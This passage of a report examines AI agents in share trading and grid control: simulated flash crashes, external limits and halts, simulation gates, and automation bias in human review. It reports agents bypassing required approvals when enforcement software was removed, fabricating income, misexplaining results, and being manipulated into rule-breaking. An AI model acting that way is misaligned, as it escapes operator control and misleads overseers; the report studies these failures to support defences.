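A trial of a few weeks includes thousands of decisions, any of which can reveal an operational fault. The missing protective orders and the deleted strategy on DXRG's platform were found within about two months. In one of DXRG's tests, 14.9% of tool calls returned errors even though the connection reported success. Agents also invented income from payments that the simulated exchange never made. Overtrading shows up quickly too. In Alpha Arena's first season, Gemini 2.5 Pro made 238 trades in 17 days and kept losing money to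 fees, while Qwen3-Max made 43.

Such trials can also suggest fixes. Barton and colleagues calculated that automatically closing each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved results by 0.39 percentage points per position, mostly by preventing the largest losses. The agents would still have lost money overall, but this fix does not depend on proof that they can choose profitable investments.

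A live trial in a quiet month cannot show how an agent behaves in a crash. A replay of an old crash is more useful, even if the model remembers it, because memory would usually make the agent look better than it is. In Wang's replay of 2020, the agents had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak and 14% at its low. By the end of June, after most of the recovery, they had bought back only to 42%.

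## Trading limits and halts, and many agents acting alike

Neither a backtest nor a short live trial can show what an agent will do in the next crash, so protection against very large losses has to come mostly from software outside the model. Brokers and exchanges have used such software for years because simpler trading programs can also run out of control. It works well against one program that trades far too much, but less well against hundreds of agents that each place an ordinary order at about the same time.

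### The checks between a program and the market

Several controls can limit a program's trading. An order-size limit rejects any single order above a set number of shares or dollars. A position limit counts what the account already holds, so it also catches a large position that a program builds from small orders. Once the account has lost a set amount, a loss limit either sells the position (a stop-loss) or blocks further trades. A halt stops a program's orders without waiting for the model to respond. An exchange can also pause trading in a share for everyone when the price moves too fast.

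Each limit, like the maximum trade size on DX Terminal Pro, restricts only what it measures. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, give an example from options trading, which Robinhood opened to customers' agents in July. An agent sells a put option, which can oblige it to buy 100 shares at $100 each, and buys a second put that lets it sell those shares at $95. It can lose at most $400 with both puts, but up to $9,900 without the second. A spending limit would not prevent the larger risk, since leaving out the second put makes the trade cheaper. The software has to calculate the most the whole position could lose before it sends the order.

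In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires some of these checks under its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies the rule to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that give customers access. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, their controls must deal with erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* explains that firms must also test the controls periodically, and that the chief executive's annual certification is based on those tests.

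An order for American shares can reach an exchange only through such a broker, so the rule also protects the market from an agent's orders. But it covers only securities, which leaves out much cryptocurrency trading, and it does not require a check on whether the investor wanted the trade.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The SEC (2013) traced the fault to Knight's order router, the software that sends orders to exchanges. The router still contained a disused function, which Knight had broken in 2005 by moving some code. In late July 2012 the firm installed new code incorrectly, and some orders then triggered the old function. Because the function could not detect when an order had been filled, it kept sending more. Knight traded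 397 million shares and eventually lost more than $460 million.

The market access rule was already in force, but Knight's risk controls had gaps. No control compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it, a check that would have clearly shown 4 million going out against 212 coming in. The account that received the unwanted shares was not linked to the automated controls on the firm's total exposure. Before the market opened, an internal system also sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and did not act on them that day.

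Knight had assessed its controls, mostly by listing them and confirming that each worked. The SEC criticised Knight for paying too little attention to what might go wrong in the router. A firm that deploys an agent could easily make the same mistake, because testing the limits it already has does not show which ones are missing. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the rule.

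### What published trading agents leave out

Wang and Saxena used a framework called FARSIGHT to rate 15 trading agents from academic papers. None of the papers describes a halt that bypasses the model. This matters because some of these agents are slow. TradingAgents, an open-source design with more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, took over four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration. If such an agent has to decide to stop, the price can fall a long way before it does.

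None of the seven designs with public code enforces a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is just a value the model writes in its report. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither.

The seven releases are academic designs, not brokers' production systems. None can send an order to a broker, so their lack of order limits is not very surprising. The danger arises when someone connects the code to a real account without adding limits. Wang and Saxena think commercial products probably share these weaknesses because their designs are similar, but did not test any. At least some products do have limits outside the model, such as Robinhood's separate account for each agent.

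The limits need to be outside the model because people can manipulate it. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as agents in simulated financial firms. Attempts to make them break the rules succeeded about 7% of the time with the most resistant model and 50% with the least. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But even a 7% failure rate is far too high if only the model's judgement protects an account, since an attacker can try again.

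### One false headline, 400 sellers

To estimate the harm that could result from the missing controls, Wang and Saxena first measured how three models trade. GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash each managed 300 shares in a company and saw recent prices, sometimes with an unsourced headline about an SEC investigation into the company's accounts. With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares.

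The researchers then built a simulated market for one share worth $100 and filled it with agents that bought and sold as often as the real models had. Each agent owned 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, the speed of TradingAgents. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100, at a rate of 80 shares per second for each dollar of the gap. Steady selling therefore lowers the price until these buyers keep up with the sellers:

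price fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

For example, someone who sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 per second, so the formula gives a fall of $2.50. The simulated fall was 2.6%. A group of 400 agents also owns 120,000 shares in total, but after a false headline they sell nearly all of them within about four minutes. The formula then gives a fall of roughly $6. The simulated fall was larger, at 9.6%, partly because each sale moves the price further when the market is volatile.

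Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5%. The headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92% of runs with 200. With 300 or more agents, it caused a crash in every run, whichever of the three models the agents followed.

Agents also made a simulated crash worse without any false news. The crash was about the size of the flash crash of May 2010, when American share prices fell about 9% and recovered within the hour. The simulated price fell 9.2% without agents and 17.3% with 400 agents that behaved like DeepSeek, which often sold when it was already losing money and the price fell sharply. The fall was 10.8% with Gemini agents and stayed at 9.2% with Luna agents, because Luna never traded on price alone.

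The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents under different controls.

| Set-up | False headline | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Agents, exchange pause only | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Agents, position and loss limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, automatic halt | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents, halt and limits together | 1.1% | 9.2% |

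The exchange pause copies the one American exchanges use for large stocks. It keeps the price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes, and stops trading if the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds. It never stopped trading in 300 headline runs, because the agents' orders arrived over several minutes and the average fell along with the price.

The automatic halt reacted faster, freezing the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. The loss limit stopped any agent from trading once it had lost 3%. Together, the halt and the limits removed both effects almost completely.

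The design of a loss limit is critical. When Wang and Saxena replaced the original limit with a stop-loss that sold the shares at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each round of sales pushed more agents past their own limits. A stop-loss becomes dangerous when many agents share the same trigger. It can still be sensible for one investor, and DXRG's researchers calculated that a similar rule would have improved results on their later platform.

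Blocking trades also has a drawback, because the investor keeps the falling shares. In the simulation, keeping them was the better choice even when the bad news was true and the company had lost 8% of its value, since agents without controls pushed the price well below the new value and sold near the bottom. But the simulated buyers always knew what the share was worth. An investor in a company that keeps declining for weeks might prefer to have sold. Halts can also start when nothing is wrong. With 400 Gemini agents, the automatic halt started an average of 2.4 times per calm hour.

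### How far the simulation applies

The simulated share is thinly traded, since selling $12 million of it over ten minutes moves the price by 2.6%. In a market ten times as deep, it took about 3,000 agents, instead of 300, to cause a crash reliably.

Each agent also has $30,000 in the same share. Wang and Saxena point out that 1,500 agents, enough to crash a market five times as deep, are only about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts. But they would hold $45 million in one company, equal to 18% of the roughly $250 million that Robinhood's customers held in all their agentic accounts in October. At that scale, Robinhood's agents seem unlikely to crash a large company's shares by themselves, though a small company's shares would be easier to move.

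Crashes also depended on the timing of trades. When each agent decided on its own schedule, at intervals of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, but 600 still crashed it in 97%. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400. When agents decided every minute instead of every four, the 2010-sized crash deepened to 35.9%, because they sold sooner as prices fell.

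The exact number of agents is therefore a poor guide to real markets. The finding that a halt outside the model helps is more robust. In all 15 variations that Wang and Saxena tried, the halt and limits together kept the average fall within 1.1 percentage points of the level without agents.

A bigger weakness is that the agents had so little information. They saw a headline, some prices and their own position, and could not look for a second source. An agent that searched the news before selling might keep its shares. In the simulation, a rule that required a second source stopped the headline crash completely. The rule worked less well when some agents wrongly accepted the headline as confirmed, as could happen if one news site copied another. When half of 400 agents made this mistake, the market still crashed in 88% of runs.

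### Do different models make the same trades?

Agents are most dangerous together when they react alike, but the three models did not always do so. Wang and Saxena showed them versions of hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three sold everything in response to a fake press release about the technology company Emulex, which had cut its market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. DeepSeek and Gemini also nearly always sold on a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon and on a false tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account. Luna almost always held in both cases, usually because the news was unconfirmed.

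When the Associated Press tweet named Barack Obama, as the 2013 original did, Gemini often recognised the hoax and sold only 28% of the time. When the tweet said "the President" instead, Gemini sold 96% of the time, so remembering an old hoax is little protection against a new one.

With an equal mix of the three models, the 2010-sized crash deepened to 12.8% instead of 17.3%, because the agents running Luna did not sell. Even with mixed models, the false headline crashed the market in every run with 400 agents.

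Other research suggests that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Wang and Saxena cite a comparison of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options, chance alone would produce 33%. Larger and more accurate models had more errors in common, even across companies. The legal research models discussed earlier also tended to fail on the same questions.

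Wang and Saxena also describe a separate simulated market, built by Ross and colleagues, in which agents that read the same misleading commentary mispriced shares together, and more capable models acted more alike. They cite another study which found that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. These experiments did not involve real share trading, but they give reason not to assume that better models, or a choice of several models, will make agents' trades more varied.

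A shared prompt can have the same effect as a shared model. For example, the wording of DXRG's prompt led its test agents to rush to sell the token DOGPANTS. A broker that writes one set of instructions for every customer's agent could cause a similar rush. The broker could also see the rush developing, because it handles all the orders, while each customer sees only their own account.

### What central banks have warned about

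Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* that agents could amplify volatility in stressed markets if they respond similarly to the same triggers. She mentioned a meltdown only as something that market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches might guard against. Wang and Saxena cite the speech and write that the Bank has warned that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown, which is a stronger claim than Breeden made. She said the Bank was working with other institutions on simulations to find out which features of agents could cause herding. She also said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though that could change quickly.

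The Bank of England's concern has grown over the past year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and make it harder to find someone to trade with (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). In June, US House Democrats had sent the SEC questions about correlated trading by agents.

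The summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published two weeks after Hall's warning, concentrates on different dangers. It cites recent incidents as evidence that individual agents and groups of agents are hard to control, and links them to cyber and operational risks and to firms' dependence on the same technology providers. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the committee had also examined what could happen to markets when many agents respond to similar information. None of these warnings reports a crash that AI agents have caused.

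### What the 72% figure measured

A widely repeated claim that 72% of US banks lack kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting model failures is based on a survey that did not include questions about whether banks had either. Wang and Saxena make the claim, citing American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*.

Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) reports that, of 230 banking professionals asked to choose the one area of AI incident response in which their institution was least prepared, 38% chose regulatory reporting of AI failures and 34% chose kill-switch protocols. The other options were compensating customers and preparing for attacks. Respondents could choose kill switches even if their bank had a well-tested one, or another area if it had none, so the 34% doesn't measure how many banks lack a kill switch. It also counts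 people rather than banks.

The meaning changed as the figure spread. The Wolters Kluwer (2026) press release already described the 34% as respondents who said that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". The headline then used "lack" for both answers and referred to banks instead of respondents. The survey suggests that many bankers worry about stopping or reporting a failed model, but it cannot show how many banks have a working kill switch. It also covered banking in general, including lending and debt collection, so it is weak evidence about trading desks.

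A kill switch alone would not be enough. Sumeet Chabria, a former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a switch nobody has tested in production is not a control, and that a bank must also decide who can use it, what should trigger it and what will take over the work. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, warned that abruptly stopping an AI system while it is processing payments could itself cause an incident. He recommended first slowing the system down, then restricting what it can do, then requiring human approval, and stopping it completely only as a last step. In a market where agents can crash a share price within minutes, at least the first of these steps would have to be automatic.

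## Checking an agent's actions before they reach physical equipment

A broker can halt a trading agent and leave the account as it is, but when a grid operator halts an agent, electricity keeps flowing through whatever lines the agent's last command left in service. The most important checks on a grid agent therefore happen before it sends a command. Most designs test the command in a simulation first, which is good at catching bad proposals but can miss errors in the data because it usually uses the same measurements and records as the agent.

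### Why operators want agents

Control rooms have become harder to run. Wind and solar output varies, and a grid with fewer large spinning generators leaves operators less time to respond to a disturbance. Operators must also gather information from several screens under time pressure. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built a prototype assistant for the Greek transmission grid and counted the steps it could save. Getting an answer from an ordinary dashboard took five to eight interactions, such as choosing a data source and entering a date, while the assistant needed one typed request. The researchers have not yet tested whether operators work faster or make fewer mistakes with it.

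Wilden (2026) reported in October, in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that utilities already use other kinds of AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. The American grid operator PJM and the utility Duke Energy use AI to speed up parts of the process for connecting new power plants, according to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*. The US Department of Energy is also funding tools to support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). An error in a connection study may cause months of delay, but engineers have much more time to find it than operators have to find an error in real-time advice.

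### From a typed request to a tested command

In most grid agents, the language model selects a calculation and a power-flow solver runs it. Engineers used these solvers long before language models existed. The solver takes the output of each generator, the demand in each area and the lines in service, and computes the flow on every line and the voltage at every bus (a junction where lines, generators or customers connect).

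Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) trace a short run of their agent, GridDebugAgent, in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*. A user asked it to disconnect one line and report any problems. The agent saved a copy of the network, took the line out of service in the simulation and ran the solver. It then looked for voltages more than 5% away from normal and found two buses with voltages 7% and 9% too high. It lowered the voltage settings of two generators, ran the solver again and found no violations.

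In its final report, the agent attributed the high voltages to the line outage. But another example in the same paper, apparently on the same network with every line in service, has exactly the same voltages at those two buses, so the outage probably did not cause them. An operator who believed the report might undo the repair once the line was back in service. Rojas and colleagues propose that operators should see only numbers that a trusted solver produced and software checked. This is a sensible rule, but it would not catch a wrong explanation of correct numbers.

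If the agent can propose real commands, the harness needs a gate between the agent and the control system. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes one. The gate copies the current state of the network, applies the proposed command to the copy and recalculates the flows. If every result is within limits, the gate releases the command. Otherwise it blocks the command and tells a human operator which limits the command would break. The agent has no credentials for the equipment, so it cannot bypass the gate.

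### Why the test has to include a failure

Suppose two parallel lines supply a town. Each is rated at 100 MW, the most it can carry continuously without overheating. An agent proposes shutting down the local power station and importing 120 MW of cheaper electricity. Each line would then carry 60 MW, which is within its rating, so a gate that only solves the power flow would approve the change.

Then a tree falls on one of the lines, and a breaker disconnects it. All 120 MW moves to the other line almost instantly, before anyone can restart the local station. That line is now 20% above its rating. It heats up and sags, and if nobody reduces the flow in time, its breaker disconnects it too and the town loses power.

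Grid operators guard against this with the N-1 rule: a network of N elements must stay within its limits after the loss of any one of them. To test a proposed change, software applies it to a copy of the network, then removes each line, transformer and generator in turn and recalculates. For the loss of a line, the calculation is approximately:

flow on line A after losing line B = flow on A before + share × flow on B before

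The share is the fraction of B's flow that moves to A. In this example there is no other route, so the share is 1 and A would carry 60 + 60 = 120 MW. If a third route could take a third of the lost flow, A would carry 60 + 40 = 100 MW, exactly at the limit. Without such a route, the two lines together can safely bring in only 100 MW, and the local station has to supply the other 20 MW. Local power costs more, so an agent told to cut costs will tend to propose changes that use up the safety margin.

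The rule has to apply to the network as it will be after the change. With 90 MW flowing into the town, an agent could disconnect one line for repairs and leave 90 MW on the other, which is within its rating. But if the remaining line then failed, the whole town would lose power. Operators may accept that risk for a few hours, but they need to know about it.

In practice, many lines can carry more than their continuous rating for a short time. If the surviving line could carry 120 MW for 15 minutes, operators might have time to restart the local station. But one storm can take out both lines if they share the same towers, so planners also study selected double failures. Checking every pair takes far more work than checking every single loss. A standard 118-bus test network has 186 lines and transformers, so it has 186 possible single losses but 17,205 possible pairs.

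### How grid agents perform in simulation

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) gave six models a solver and asked them to find the cheapest generation plan for the 118-bus network that respected its operating limits. GridDebugAgent had the harder task of repairing 39 simulated networks, most of which had faults such as overloaded lines or abnormal voltages. The Greek prototype used a small open model to handle 118 control-room tasks, five times each.

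| Agent | Simulated network | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridMind (Jin and colleagues) | 118 buses | Find the cheapest generation plan | 100% with all six models |
| GridDebugAgent (Rojas and colleagues) | 14, 30 and 57 buses | Remove every violation | 61.5%, 46.2% and 23.1% |
| The same task with one attempt and no solver | 14, 30 and 57 buses | Remove every violation | 0%, 23.1% and 0% |
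| Greek prototype (Mylonas and colleagues) | 35 buses | Answer questions, run simulations, propose actions | 93.7% |

GridMind's perfect score shows that the models could call a solver reliably, but its N-1 results are less reassuring. Jin and colleagues had no reference answer for these, so they compared the models with one another. Five models identified the same five critical lines and gave a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini identified a slightly different set and gave a worst overload of 165%. A network has only one worst overload, so either at least one result was wrong or the models had checked different things. The researchers attributed the difference to the models themselves. If they are right, ordinary code should determine what to check instead of the model, because it can remove each of the 186 elements in turn, in the same way every time.

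A later test on planning tasks supports the same conclusion. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) reports that four agents performed three tasks well but did not check enough outages to find one line whose loss left no workable way to run the network. An engineer would treat that loss as a possible blackout, which is more serious than an outage that only raises costs.

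GridDebugAgent fully repaired 17 of the 39 networks and cut total violations from 497 to 237. It did worse as the networks grew. Its average number of tool calls rose from 13 on the smallest network to 42.5 on the largest, and it ran out of steps on larger networks. A repair counted as a success if the solver found no remaining violations, whether or not the network could survive the loss of another line. The agent could also cut customers' demand, and the success rate does not show how much it cut.

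Without a solver, the same model repaired only three networks. This comparison exaggerates the solver's contribution, because the model also had only one attempt and no feedback. A separate test by Rojas and colleagues provides cleaner evidence. When Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 calculated the flows on the 118-bus network themselves, their average error was 54 to 99 MW per line, compared with at most 0.0025 MW when they used a solver. GridDebugAgent ran on GPT-4o, which is more than two years old. A newer model would probably repair more networks, but it would still need the solver.

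Results also vary widely between models. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026) tested six models on studies of how a grid behaves just after a fault, with ten sessions for each model. Two models completed the work in all ten sessions, two in nine, one in seven and one in none. A utility could therefore lose a working assistant just by changing models.

In the Greek prototype, software outside the model enforced four rules. The agent could use only approved tools, could take only a limited number of steps, and needed approval for any action with side effects. The fourth rule was that the software inserted every number in the agent's answers directly from the data or solver. Mylonas and colleagues found no breach in 590 runs, or in 1,416 runs across four models. When they removed the software, the same model carried out all 45 actions that needed approval without waiting for it, and only 39% of its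 answers contained no unsupported numbers.

The prototype still made mistakes that the rules could not prevent. In 11 runs, it chose the wrong data or settings, such as using the generation forecast to answer a question about forecast demand. In three others, it proposed an action on one line when the operator had asked for two. A simulation gate might not catch these errors, because a command can be safe for the grid and still differ from what the operator wanted.

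The simulated networks in the table have at most 118 buses, while models of large real grids can have tens of thousands. The standard test networks have been public for decades and probably appear in the AI models' training data, so Rojas and colleagues changed the loads and generator settings at random in their power-flow test. The Greek prototype used real historical measurements, but its steady-state model leaves out the seconds after a fault. None of these tests included control-room conditions such as a repair crew on the phone, many alarms at once, or a switch whose position differed from the records.

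Better test design can fix part of this. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) uses a hidden evaluator that recalculates the physics behind an agent's report, so an agent cannot pass just by writing a convincing report. But the evaluator still works on a simulated network.

### When the simulation is wrong

Rafy tested TwinGridShield on a 14-bus network, using a random generator to imitate an agent under attack. The generator proposed 421 unsafe commands in 500 trials, and TwinGridShield blocked all of them. A check that only validated each command's format blocked none, and a filter that looked for suspicious text in the agent's input let 210 through.

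Rafy used the same network model to decide which commands were unsafe and to run the gate, so, as he says, the result of zero out of 421 shows only that the software correctly applies its own rules. He therefore also tested the gate on networks that differed from its model. When the demand at each bus differed from the measured value by up to 20%, the gate accepted 5.6% of unsafe commands. When the lines' true ratings were 20% below those in the model, it accepted 30.1%.

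The two lines into the town show why wrong ratings are so harmful. Suppose the records list each line at 100 MW, but ageing equipment has reduced the true limit to 80 MW. An agent proposes to bring in 96 MW, or 48 MW per line. An N-1 check approves this because, according to the records, either line could carry the full 96 MW alone. If one line then failed, the other would carry all 96 MW, 20% above its true limit. Improving the agent or the solver would not prevent this, because the error is in the records.

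TwinGridShield's listed rules also cover only the state of the network immediately after the command. They don't require the network to survive the loss of another line, so the gate would approve the original proposal to put 60 MW on each line. The gate also uses a simplified power-flow calculation that leaves out voltage. Both gaps look fixable, because the gate usually took less than half a millisecond on this small network, which leaves plenty of time for more tests.

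### Checks that share the agent's data

A check is independent if it does not share the data, model or assumptions of the thing it checks. A simulation gate is independent of the agent's reasoning, since it blocks any action that causes an overload in simulation, however persuasive the agent's explanation is. But it usually relies on the same information about the grid as the agent.

Suppose the two lines into the town carry 60 MW each, but someone has entered the wrong scaling factor for their meters, so the control room's displays show 40 MW for each. The agent calculates a total of 80 MW and proposes bringing in another 15 MW. The gate approves because it calculates that if one line failed, the other could carry all 95 MW. The remaining line would actually have to carry 135 MW. The agent and the gate agree only because they use the same wrong readings, so their agreement is no evidence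 that the change is safe. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) found in simulation that when the shared data were corrupted, a gate that relied on them approved most unsafe requests, while one with separate evidence approved far fewer.

Using a different language model as the checker does not solve this problem if it reads the same data. Even separately written programs can fail together. Xia cites experiments in which independently developed versions of a program did so more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated.

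Checks are usually only partly independent, so an operator has to ask which errors each one could catch. A second solver from another company could catch a programming error in the first, but not a wrong meter reading. A separate meter could catch the wrong reading, but not an outdated line rating, which someone might find only by inspecting the equipment. For the most serious commands, operators can ask a field crew to look at a switch and confirm its position, which is slow but doesn't depend on the control room's records.

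### Protection that acts whatever the agent does

Some unsafe commands will get past any gate, and equipment also fails without a command. The next safeguard is the protective relay, which disconnects a line when its current passes a set value. Many relays act faster as the current rises, so they tolerate a mild overload for a while but respond to a short circuit almost at once. On a transmission line, the relay and breaker typically clear a short circuit in about a tenth of a second. The Greek prototype took about two seconds to answer a request, so it would be too slow for this job even if it were always right. Rojas and colleagues list real-time control and the coordination of protection among the uses of agents that remain open.

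Relays protect equipment by cutting off power. In the town example, a relay might save the overloaded line by disconnecting it, but the town would still lose power. In a larger network, the flow would move to other lines and could overload those too. Grids have further automatic defences, such as disconnecting some customers when the frequency falls, but these also cut off part of the supply to preserve the rest. An operator therefore cannot skip the N-1 check and rely on relays to deal with mistakes.

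Protection is independent only if the agent cannot change it. Engineers can change the settings on many modern relays remotely. If an agent has access to the same engineering software, one bad action could overload a line and raise the setting at which the relay should have disconnected it. The agent should have no permission to change relay settings or switch protection off. It could still draft new settings, but engineers would need to test them as they would anyone else's. They would also need to check the line ratings used to choose the settings, because a wrong rating could make both the gate and the relay respond incorrectly.

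Nuclear plants separate control from protection especially strictly. A reactor's protection system typically has several sets of sensors and shuts the reactor down automatically when enough of them show that a limit has been passed, without waiting for the operators or the normal control system. Mylonas and colleagues report that when researchers tried to mislead language models operating a simulated nuclear plant, added guardrails helped some models more than others. A plant should therefore not rely on a model's guardrails in place of automatic shutdown. In the sponsored article *AI in nuclear operations*, Martin and Tylecote (2026), who had no obvious reason to play down the benefits, report that AI has had mixed results at real nuclear utilities.

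Because protective systems perform only a few fixed functions, engineers can also hold them to numerical safety targets for how rarely they may fail.

### What CISA and its partners advise

The main official guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 3 December 2025 with eight partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, such as grid switches, pumps and turbines.

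The agencies say that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information that misleads operators. They are referring to physical safety, so the statement concerns harm to people and property, not every decision a utility makes.

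The agencies expect utilities to use language models mostly in their business networks, possibly on data exported from operational systems. They expect mainly predictive models closer to the equipment, for example to detect early signs of a fault. They do not ban agents, and they accept that AI may recommend actions to operators.

Safety decisions on a grid are hard to separate from other decisions. In the town example, the economic decision to use the cheapest power station removed the margin that kept the town supplied with power. Disconnecting a line so that a crew can work on it is plainly a safety decision. If an agent only summarises the maintenance schedule and leaves out the crew, a person still makes the decision, but without knowing that the crew is there. A utility that follows the guidance therefore has to consider how operators will use an agent's answers, as well as which commands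 the agent can send.

Much of the practical advice fits the designs described above. The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and returning to conventional automation or manual operation when the AI performs badly. They say data should flow out of the operational network without giving the AI a permanent connection back into it. They advise utilities to begin on test systems, move to realistic equipment that is not in service, and only then try the AI in production. They come closest to recommending an independent check when they advise that staff learn to compare the AI's output with other evidence, such as separate voltage readings, temperature sensors or what they can see and hear.

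The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to take over manually. A New York audit of utilities cited a similar risk in their "growing dependency" on AI, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

The guidance is voluntary and rarely specifies what level of performance is enough. Its worked example is an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The example includes targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but its only standard for false alarms is that they be "rare". A utility has to set its own numerical limits on false alarms and missed failures.

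The document's version history lists only the original December 2025 edition, and a copy of CISA's guidance on an Australian government site has the same wording on safety decisions. CISA and five partner agencies published separate guidance on agents on 1 May 2026. It is also addressed to critical infrastructure, but it covers agents in IT environments, according to NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), so it does not replace the December advice. TechInformed reported that the agencies recommend starting with low-risk tasks and not giving agents broad access to critical systems.

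Utilities may find the advice on records hardest to follow. The December guidance recommends logging an AI system's inputs and outputs under an identity that distinguishes its actions from those of people and other machines. Yet one expert told Wilden in October that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. After a near miss, such a utility could not tell whether the agent had misread good data or the meters had supplied bad data, so it would not know which to fix.

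## Human approval and manual takeover

Utilities, law firms and brokers rely on a person to catch what the software misses. A grid operator issues the command an agent proposes, a lawyer signs the draft, and a customer can approve each trade. In experiments, professionals usually do better with AI advice than without it, but they often accept wrong advice even after reaching the right answer themselves. Taking over an agent's work requires a different ability from checking it, and many industrial sites do not know how long they could operate manually.

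### What a person needs in order to refuse

Suppose a grid agent asks an operator to approve a switching plan. Her approval protects the grid only if she has enough time to think about the plan before it takes effect. She has to understand what the plan will do, and the agent's summary may not tell her. She also needs some information that did not come through the agent, such as what the repair crew tells her by phone. She needs the authority to refuse, and if she has to justify every refusal to her manager but never an approval, she will learn to approve. If she does refuse, or stops the agent altogether, someone has to be able to do the work without it.

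None of these conditions makes up for a weakness in another. A lawyer with a week to review a memo and full authority to reject it still can't spot a missing contract if the memo is all she reads.

New York's model court rule, which judges may adopt, directs lawyers to "carefully review" AI-assisted filings. To judge how much protection this gives, a court would need to know how often reviewers accept correct output and how often they catch errors. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, found no body of evidence on how easily lawyers can detect AI errors. The best measurements of how well people review AI output come from medicine and software development.

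### What happens when the advice is wrong

Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice without adequate checking. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in mid-2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower on average. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial does not show whether flawed advice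 was worse than none.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but in 17 of the 48 cases where the doctor was initially right and the assistant was wrong, the doctor abandoned the correct answer.

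When doctors thought a cited source supported the assistant's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. These numbers are small, and the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been more plausible in other ways. The result still matters for lawyers, because agents often cite real cases for points those cases don't support.

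Experience only partly protects reviewers from an AI system's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The researchers had simulated the system and made it right on the first ten mammograms to build trust. When it suggested the wrong category, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

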